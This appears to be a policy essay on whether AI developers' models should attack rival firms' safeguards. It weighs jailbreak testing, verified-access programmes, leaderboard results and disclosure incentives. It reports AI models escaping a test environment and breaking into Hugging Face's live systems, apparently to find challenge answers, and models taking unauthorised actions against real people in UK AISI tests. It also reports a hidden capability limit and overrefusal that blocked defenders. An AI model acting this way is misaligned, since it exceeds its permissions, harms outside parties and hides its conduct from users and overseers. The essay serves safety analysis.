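OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from "circumventing our safeguards", a rule that covers only OpenAI's own. A rival's safeguards could come under the broader ban on the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". That ban clearly covers breaking into a rival's servers, but it may not cover talking the rival's chatbot into a harmful answer, for the same reason that many jailbreaks don't fit the usual definition of a software flaw. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners after considering who they are, what they want to do and what precautions they will take.

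Anthropic's written policy is stricter about other companies' guardrails than about its own. The policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, allows jailbreaks of Claude that Anthropic has authorised, but the clause on other platforms' guardrails has no such exception.

Google's security rule also covers other companies' services. But its only example of getting around safety filters is a customer manipulating Google's own model, and a Google help page describes the rule as protecting only Google's services.

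Developers also publish rules for how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new rule that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work or acting indirectly. Suppose GPT refuses to give a user instructions for a nerve agent, and the user then asks GPT to extract the instructions from a competitor's chatbot. On a natural reading, the new rule forbids this. It wouldn't obviously forbid testing whether the competitor's chatbot will tell a rude joke.

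Under the version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Claude should evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. This is fairly close to a rule on attacking other models, but evaluating a model doesn't always involve attacking its safeguards.

Microsoft's rules are still a draft, and the company has asked the public for comments. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An attacking model would therefore have to stop at any limit its operator had set, but this requirement doesn't settle whether it should agree to attack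 in the first place. Microsoft's practice is clearer, because since 2024 it has given away PyRIT, a red-teaming tool that can use one language model to attack another.

### A tester and a criminal can send the same request

Suppose a bank hires a consultant to test its customer service chatbot, and the consultant asks Claude to write 200 messages that might get the chatbot to break its rules. The consultant has the bank's permission, but nothing in the request proves it, and a fraudster could send the same request.

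The consultant could paste in a signed letter, but the fraudster could forge one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them and gives quoted text no authority of its own. It also says that a model used through the API can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the customer whose software sends the requests. The model may therefore be unable to identify whom it is helping, let alone who authorised the work. The 2026 revision left this ranking largely unchanged, according to Mowshowitz.

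The developer therefore has to choose one response for everyone who might send the request. Anthropic's constitution recommends imagining the full range of likely senders and refusing some requests even if only one sender in a million would do harm.

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the share of senders who are malicious, *B* the benefit of helping an honest sender, and *H* the harm a malicious one would do with the result. Let *d* be the chance that a refusal would actually prevent that harm. Helping everyone is better than refusing everyone if:

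(1 − p)B > pdH

If one sender in 100 is malicious and a refusal always stops them, helping is worthwhile as long as *H* is less than 99 times *B*. If a refusal stops only one malicious sender in ten, the limit rises to 990 times *B*. If the developer checks its customers so well that only one in 10,000 is malicious, the limit is 9,999 times *B*, even if refusals always work.

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for attacks on AI safeguards. People who want models to refuse mostly believe *d* is high, while people who think refusal is futile believe it is close to zero. Supporters of verified access want to lower *p*. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could fail the test on any of these views, because *H* might be millions of deaths.

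### How Anthropic draws the line for hacking

The four categories that Anthropic uses for Fable 5's cyber classifiers are a detailed attempt to deal with this problem in computer security.

| Category | Some of Anthropic's examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Red-teaming, bug bounties, writing attack code, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
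| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any blocks are probably mistakes |

Anthropic decides which requests to allow by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain. For example, professional testers regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits this because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders.

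Under these categories, a tester can follow Anthropic's usage policy and still be blocked. The policy permits security testing with the system owner's consent, but the classifiers are meant to block much of this testing even with consent. Anthropic says a block doesn't by itself mean the customer has broken a rule.

It isn't clear which category an attack on another AI model's safeguards belongs to. "Red teaming" is on the high-risk list, but the items around it concern computers and networks. Neither that list nor Anthropic's list of topics outside the classifiers' scope mentions other companies' AI safeguards. A jailbreak can also be ordinary prose with no code, so a classifier trained to recognise hacking might miss it.

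Anthropic's comparison of the benefits to attackers and defenders still gives sensible answers in some cases. Writing test requests for a small developer's own new classifier helps defenders a lot and attackers little. A program that keeps producing universal jailbreaks for biological weapons belongs near the prohibited end, at least when the target developer hasn't asked for it. For the many jobs between these two, the answer depends on whether the target developer has given permission.

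### The case for refusing

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver warn of what they call alignment regression, in which more capable models wear down the safeguards of other models. They want developers to train models both to resist jailbreaks and not to act as jailbreak agents. If the off-the-shelf models in their experiment had refused, an unskilled attacker would have had to find another model or learn how to jailbreak the target themselves.

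Refusal also lets one developer protect many others. If Google trains Gemini not to build jailbreaks, that protects every company whose safeguards Gemini might have broken, including companies that never respond to vulnerability reports.

But a refusal without exceptions would also have stopped Hagendorff and colleagues from using the hosted models in their study, and it would hinder developers who generate attacks to strengthen their own safeguards. A large developer can generate these attacks with an internal model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI may do with its automated attackers, but a university or a small company usually has to rent another developer's model.

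### Does refusal only hamper defenders?

Opponents of refusal argue that criminals will use an open-weight model instead, so only honest people will lose access. They have a good example in Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it tried to use American frontier models to investigate a break-in it had suffered, but their guardrails obstructed the work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

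The same example weakens the claim that *only* defenders suffer. If an open-weight model is good enough for a criminal, it is probably good enough for a defender, as GLM-5.2 was for Hugging Face. Refusal then delays both of them. It may hurt the defender more, because an attack in progress continues during the delay and some organisations don't allow Chinese models.

Where open-weight models aren't good enough at attacking safeguards, refusal by the best closed models keeps the best tools from both criminals and honest testers. UK AISI has estimated how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for building jailbreaks, so it's unclear how much refusal would delay an attacker. The delay will probably shrink if open-weight models continue to catch up.

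### Giving verified users wider access

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to give some customers more help with hacking than they give others. Daybreak Blue, one of two levels in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, gives vetted users frontier models without the system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI recommends it for defensive work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents, according to The Next Web.

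Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, write attack code and refuse fewer requests. OpenAI announced it three days after delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. The Next Web doesn't consider this a reversal, because the specialised model went only to people OpenAI had vetted.

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's internal test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for general users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users. Removing the outer guardrails for Daybreak Blue users made almost no difference to these requests, probably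 because Sol's training made it refuse them anyway.

This would matter if developers followed Hagendorff and colleagues' advice. A developer that blocks jailbreak-building with a classifier can switch the classifier off for a trusted tester, but one that trains its model to refuse may have to train and guard a second model for trusted testers, as OpenAI did for hacking.

Daybreak and Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, are aimed at ordinary computer security, and it isn't clear that either covers attacks on another company's AI safeguards.

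#### Identity is not permission

A verified professional may have Google's permission to test Gemini but no permission to test Grok, so the maker of the attacking model would need the target developer to confirm permission for a named product and a fixed period. OpenAI already has a way to pass such a confirmation to its models, through the system messages that rank above a customer's instructions and that only OpenAI can write. If OpenAI verified the permission itself, the model wouldn't have to judge a letter pasted into the conversation.

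The drawback is that the target developer could veto its critics. A university or an independent body could vouch for some testers instead, as Longpre and his colleagues suggested for safe harbours. Competitors would also reveal their plans to each other. If Google wanted to use Claude to test Grok, for example, Anthropic would learn about it. A researcher with no employer might also struggle to pass a check designed for companies.

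The maker doesn't need to check every request this carefully. For a test of whether a chatbot will swear, *H* is so small that helping everyone makes sense.

### Will a model attack its own maker's safeguards?

Suppose Claude would help users attack Gemini's safeguards but not its own. The public would hear more about Google's weaknesses than about Anthropic's, which would suit Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that it has its own testers and bounties, and that it needn't supply the tools for attacks on its own service. Either self-interest or these reasons could explain the difference in Claude's behaviour.

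In the reverse case, Claude would help to attack Claude's safeguards but not Gemini's. The innocent explanation is stronger here, because Anthropic can authorise an attack on its own product but not on Google's. But if every developer's model behaved this way, none would help to expose a competitor's weaknesses, and customers would find it harder to compare safeguards. That outcome might suit all the developers, even if they never made the sort of agreement that competition law forbids.

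Outsiders could look for favouritism by sending a model the same requests with the company names swapped. The developer would have to explain any difference in the responses, though a difference wouldn't prove self-interest. No such comparison seems to have been published, and an outsider who ran one without permission might break the developer's usage policies.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should help in the same way whether or not a request would hurt Anthropic's interests. OpenAI has committed to optimising its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. These commitments are statements of intent, and neither specifically mentions attacks on safeguards.

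Anthropic has already had to change a restriction that looked self-interested. When Fable 5 came out, a paragraph in a 319-page document revealed that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same work. By the next day, the company had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

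A hidden restriction on red-teaming would do more damage than that one, which covered other work. If a model secretly writes weak attacks, the tester may conclude that the safeguard is strong, whereas an open refusal makes it clear that no test has taken place. Developers should therefore make any limits on this work visible.

### Why the model can't be trusted to check permission

OpenAI's own models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had given GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a hacking challenge, with their cyber safeguards reduced. The models left the test environment and got into part of Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to look for the challenge's answers.

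In tests that same month, UK AISI recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute says all 19 came from a few connected behaviours. It had switched off the cyber classifiers, deliberately given the models internet access, and not told them to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* also describes a test by the firm Irregular in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. According to Axios' source, the people running such tests hadn't fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards.

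These attacks show that a model can exceed its permission even when professionals run the test. But they targeted ordinary computer systems, under conditions most customers never get, so they don't show how often a customer's model would do the same.

Better instructions may not be enough to prevent unauthorized attacks. When UK AISI replayed its scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). A model's correct answer about what it is permitted to do is therefore weak evidence that it will stay within those limits.

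OpenAI's revised Model Spec requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in an apparent simulation, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. The exception is also a weakness, because the person giving the instruction may be wrong. In the Irregular case, a test meant for a fictional company reached a real one.

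The testers have responded with controls outside the model. UK AISI is building network controls that restrict when its agents can access the internet, and live monitoring meant to block an attack before it reaches an outside system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI concluded that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models, and it now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

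An operator testing a rival's chatbot could connect the attacking model only to the service the target developer had approved, and cut the connection when the agreed period ended. If Google had permitted a test of Gemini and the attacking model tried to attack Grok instead, the request would fail, even if the model had concluded that it had permission.

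## Does this work make AI systems safer overall?

Even a permitted and well-controlled attack improves safety only if the target developer fixes the weaknesses it finds. The benefit of the fix must also outweigh the harmless requests it blocks and the risk that the attack technique leaks. There is good evidence that a few companies fix what outsiders find, but much less evidence that other companies benefit.

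### Do developers fix what testers find?

OpenAI has published the most detail about its repairs. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. The best jailbreak from that search let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking test despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI's repairs.

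UK AISI also tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Unlike criminals, the institute could see the reasoning of one of OpenAI's monitoring systems and how the classifiers labelled each request, which helped its testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

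The repairs seem to have carried over to the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying attacks on Astra, and that four private organisations found no new jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find some in its own searches, and says it addressed them. Without its classifiers, Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of adversarial requests about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had other AI models write the requests specifically to break its earlier models. But half the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra had probably learned to refuse more than just known attacks.

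Reports can also help people who had no part in the original test. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and published papers. Earlier research had found that jailbreaking a model tends to make its answers worse, which would limit the harm. Zhu and colleagues found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0% on the hacking test under its best jailbreak with blocking switched off, against 83.6% without the jailbreak. Developers therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers.

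All of these testers were contractors, government institutes or bounty hunters, and the developers had invited most of them. By contrast, there is little direct evidence that developers act on reports from rivals. Google and OpenAI both acted on Carlini and colleagues' warning, but there seems to be no public account of the repairs that followed Microsoft's warning about Skeleton Key. A rival's report should be as useful as a contractor's if the developer acts on it.

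### Has it become harder to break the best safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the attack times that Davies described in his talk but does not name the models. Each attack time is how long an expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
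| Recent models from two companies (same type of request) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The kind of work needed for an attack changed, as well as the time. In the first comparison, the public attack on the older model worked on 98% of the harmful requests, and the new, more complex attack on its successor worked on 89%. Almost anybody could have copied the public attack, but the institute thinks a novice would need far longer than seven hours to invent the new one.

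The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Two models and one subject are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since that subject, biology, is among those developers defend best.

The 2026 results on hacking don't continue the trend. The institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version. Three months later, the institute could still jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

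OpenAI's safeguards may still have been improving despite this. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, and he calls attack time a pretty rough metric. If the defence and the attackers both get twice as good, the time stays the same. Measuring the defence alone would require running the same attacks on each new model. OpenAI does this with old jailbreaks, but a fixed set gets easier to defend against once the developer has seen it.

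Figures from the institute also support Davies's view that safeguards don't improve just because models do. It found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they had resisted attacks in a public contest.

### Do the gains reach other developers?

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models. The team combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tried them on requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. An attack had to pass two smaller tests before the team ran it on all 72 requests in a subject to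 see whether it was universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. The true counts may be higher, because when the team checked 600 results by hand, the automatic grader had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes. However, the team didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would have helped an attacker.

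UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its own testing, so the zeros don't mean that the two best models are secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. Such attacks work better against strong defences but cost more to run.

Some protection spreads between developers. Timm and colleagues adapted the public techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions already. The ability to block variations hasn't spread. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered defences in May and July 2025 and described them publicly, so Google and SpaceXAI had about a year to copy them. SpaceXAI improved only in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model did no better, and in some cases worse.

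The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices, also found large differences. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its Summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. They say a C+ means uneven testing with "little external input". Google got the same grade as the two companies whose models FAR.AI couldn't break, so a company's testing practices are evidently a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. But no company in this group earned a B or higher for assessing its own risks, which supports the case for letting outsiders do more of the assessment.

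These gaps matter because attackers can choose which model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. If a rival developer reports one more jailbreak to Anthropic and Anthropic blocks it, an attacker who can get the same help from Grok loses very little.

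Fixing a safeguard matters more when the better-defended model can do things the others can't. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability before criminals can cheaply use it. By that reasoning, finding a jailbreak in a leading model helps defenders most in the few months before models with weaker safeguards catch up.

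### What the work costs

Stronger safeguards usually block more honest users. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with safeguards on, using requests it had sorted into harmful and benign. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose Astra receives 1,000 benign biology requests for every harmful one, and the models treat them as they did in SecureBio's test. The change would block 37 more of the benign requests and stop the harmful one about 17% of the time, so Astra would turn away roughly 220 benign requests for each extra harmful one it stopped. That seems a small number to turn away to stop a question about growing a dangerous virus, but it would be a large one if the same answer were in a textbook.

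Developers can sometimes make a model both answer more benign requests and handle harmful ones more safely. In OpenAI's own biology test, which leaves out the classifiers, GPT-5.4 answered 69.6% of benign requests and responded safely to 96.1% of the most severe harmful requests. Astra answered 97.8% and responded safely to 99.8%. A hurried repair after an embarrassing report may block too many benign requests at first, as the new classifier for Fable 5 did, but the overblocking needn't be permanent.

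Safeguards hinder security professionals more than most users. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating a software flaw, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue users. Defenders who have not been accepted into Daybreak Blue lose a tool that could help them decide which flaws to fix first. However, general fear of misuse explains these restrictions better than any particular jailbreak report does.

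#### Staff time

Each report also takes time from people who could be repairing something else. There seem to be no public figures on how many jailbreak reports developers receive or how many turn out to be trivial, so nobody outside the companies can say how much time they take. Open-source maintainers have had trouble with AI-written reports, which suggests that the workload could grow quickly if attacking models begin to write jailbreak reports in bulk.

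Automatic screening would help developers sort through jailbreak reports. OpenAI first checks whether an attack works on several requests, then runs promising attacks through longer hacking tests. But a developer that relied on a grader like FAR.AI's to discard weak reports would also discard nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks, so it would need people to check at least a sample of the rejected reports.

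#### Help for criminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't trace the jailbreaks used by Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals to published research, so we can't tell from those cases whether researchers supplied the techniques. The link would be hard to prove anyway, because a criminal who copies a technique from a forum has no reason to record which paper it came from.

Published techniques can work, as UK AISI's 10-minute jailbreak showed. FAR.AI says anyone could find the ingredients of some of its successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching. A criminal would still have to combine them, and FAR.AI's cost estimates assume an attacker who already has its software. The danger comes mostly from publication, so it is a weak objection to a rival that reports its findings only to the target.

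### What rival developers gain and lose

Contractors get paid for finding jailbreaks, whether or not the results embarrass anyone. A rival developer has more complicated incentives.

Suppose developers A and B have each found a jailbreak in the other's model. Each can report it privately or announce that the other's safeguards failed, without publishing the technique. Suppose also that a developer gains 3 points in new customers by exposing its rival and loses 4 points if it is exposed. Receiving a private report is worth 2 points because it allows a quiet repair, and sending one earns nothing. Each developer does better by announcing, whatever the other does, but if both announce, each loses 1 point, while each would gain 2 if both reported privately. These numbers are invented, but any that rank the outcomes in the same order would create the same problem.

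| | B reports privately | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports privately** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −4, B gets 5 |
| **A exposes B** | A gets 5, B gets −4 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 3 points more by exposing B, whatever B does, and B likewise gets 3 more by exposing A. If they meet only once, they will therefore both choose exposure and end up with −1 each, although private reports would have given them 2 each.

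#### When repeated dealings keep the peace

Real developers release new models several times a year, so they can respond to how a rival behaved last time. Suppose each developer reports privately until the other exposes it, and always chooses exposure after that. If A exposes its rival first, it gains an extra 3 points in that round but loses 3 in every later round, because it gets −1 instead of 2.

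Future points are worth less than present ones, partly because there may not be another round. Let *d* be the value today of one point in the next round. The total cost of breaking the arrangement is then:

3d + 3d² + 3d³ + … = 3d / (1 − d)

The long-run loss from breaking the arrangement is at least as large as the 3-point gain when *d* is at least one half. Two developers that expect to keep testing each other, and that care about the next round at least half as much as this one, therefore have a selfish reason to report privately. If *d* is 0.8, a developer that breaks the arrangement gains 3 points but loses 12 in the long run.

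OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the temptation further in 2025 by publishing their findings about each other on the same day, so neither could collect 5 points by exposing the other while its own failures stayed private.

The arrangement can also keep both developers silent, which is worse. A developer that finds a jailbreak in a rival's model and tells nobody does as well as one that reports it, and avoids the work of writing a report. If both do this, neither is embarrassed, but neither repairs the flaws the other found. The table also leaves out the public, which benefits from repairs and may need to know that a product failed.

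#### When restraint breaks down

A product launch can raise the reward for exposing a competitor. Suppose B is about to release a model that will take many of A's customers, and news of a jailbreak that week would be worth 15 points to A instead of 3. With *d* at 0.8, A would lose only 12 points later, so A would do better to expose B now. A company that expects to leave the market or run out of money has a low *d*, and may do the same for a much smaller reward.

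Attention from a regulator has a similar effect, because a report to officials may get the rival's product taken off sale, as happened to Fable 5. It also does more lasting damage. If a private report can reach the government and lead to a ban, receiving one may be as bad as being exposed, so its value falls from 2 to −4. Two developers that report privately would then get −4 each, while two that expose each other would still get −1, so neither would lose anything any longer by breaking the arrangement.

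The same fear of the regulator can discourage a company from testing its own product. If finding and fixing a jailbreak gains the company 2 points, but each finding has a 3% chance of leading to a ban that loses it 100, the company loses an average of 1 point per finding. This assumes that nobody else would have found the jailbreak. If outsiders probably will, avoiding tests gives the company little protection, so capable rivals may push it to test more even when it fears the regulator.

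Restraint also requires that each developer be able to hurt the other. Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak in B's model every round, but B finds one in A's only every fourth round. If both report the jailbreaks privately, A averages half a point a round. If both expose them, A averages 2, because it gains 3 every round and loses 4 only every fourth round. No threat from B would persuade A to stop exposing jailbreaks, however much A values future rounds.

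FAR.AI's results suggest that the industry is about as lopsided as this example. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably embarrass Google or SpaceXAI much more often than Google or SpaceXAI could embarrass them, at least with the kinds of attack FAR.AI used. Fear of retaliation should therefore be a fairly weak reason for them to hold back, though they may still do so because of the law, business ties or fear of making every AI company look unsafe. In the example, cooperation is easiest between the companies with the strongest safeguards. This fits what happened in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other. They had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison a year later.

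### Weighing the two cases

There is a good case that developers strengthen security by attacking each other's safeguards, provided the target fixes the weaknesses they find. Outside testers have repeatedly found jailbreaks that OpenAI then blocked, and at least for biology, the best safeguards have become much harder to break. Rivals have the staff and computing power to do the same work, and they can compare products, which no company can do by testing only its own. For example, Anthropic's tests of o4-mini in 2025 found a weakness that OpenAI's own jailbreak test had missed.

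The case that such attacks erode security is strongest when the target doesn't fix the flaws they reveal, or when the attacker publishes a working technique. The findings then help criminals see where to attack. Commercial rivalry makes this more likely, because a competitor may benefit most from exposing a flaw before the target has had time to fix it.

On the present evidence, private attacks on the best-defended models probably do more good than harm, but most of the remaining danger from easy jailbreaks comes from other developers' models. A company that has ignored a year of public advice is unlikely to change because of another private report. Published comparisons like FAR.AI's may get it to change, because customers and regulators can act on them. These comparisons don't need to include the attacks.

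A second comparison would test that hope. If Google's and SpaceXAI's next models are as resistant as Anthropic's and OpenAI's to the same kinds of attack, public ranking would be part of the reason. If they can still be broken for under $300, publishing the ranking has mostly helped attackers choose which models to use. Comparing the two versions of Grok can't settle this, because FAR.AI tested both before it published anything.

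It would also help to know what attackers do after a refusal. If most give up, each repair prevents harm even while weaker models exist, but if most switch to another company's model, hardening the leading models achieves little beyond the adaptation buffer. Developers can see part of this in their own records of banned accounts and could learn more by comparing records with each other.

If investigators traced a serious crime to a published attack, that would be a strong reason not to publish such attacks. It would be a much weaker reason to avoid reporting them privately, unless the technique had leaked from a private report.

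Finally, nobody knows whether rivals find jailbreaks that contractors and government testers miss. A developer could estimate this by having two teams attack the same model separately and counting how many jailbreaks both found. If each team finds 10 and they have five in common, a standard method from wildlife surveys is to multiply 10 by 10 and divide by five, for an estimated total of 20. The teams would have found 15 of those between them. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 100, with 81 still undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, which is never quite true, so it usually underestimates the total. But if rivals and invited testers found nearly all the same jailbreaks, there would be much less reason to accept the commercial risks of letting rivals attack the model.
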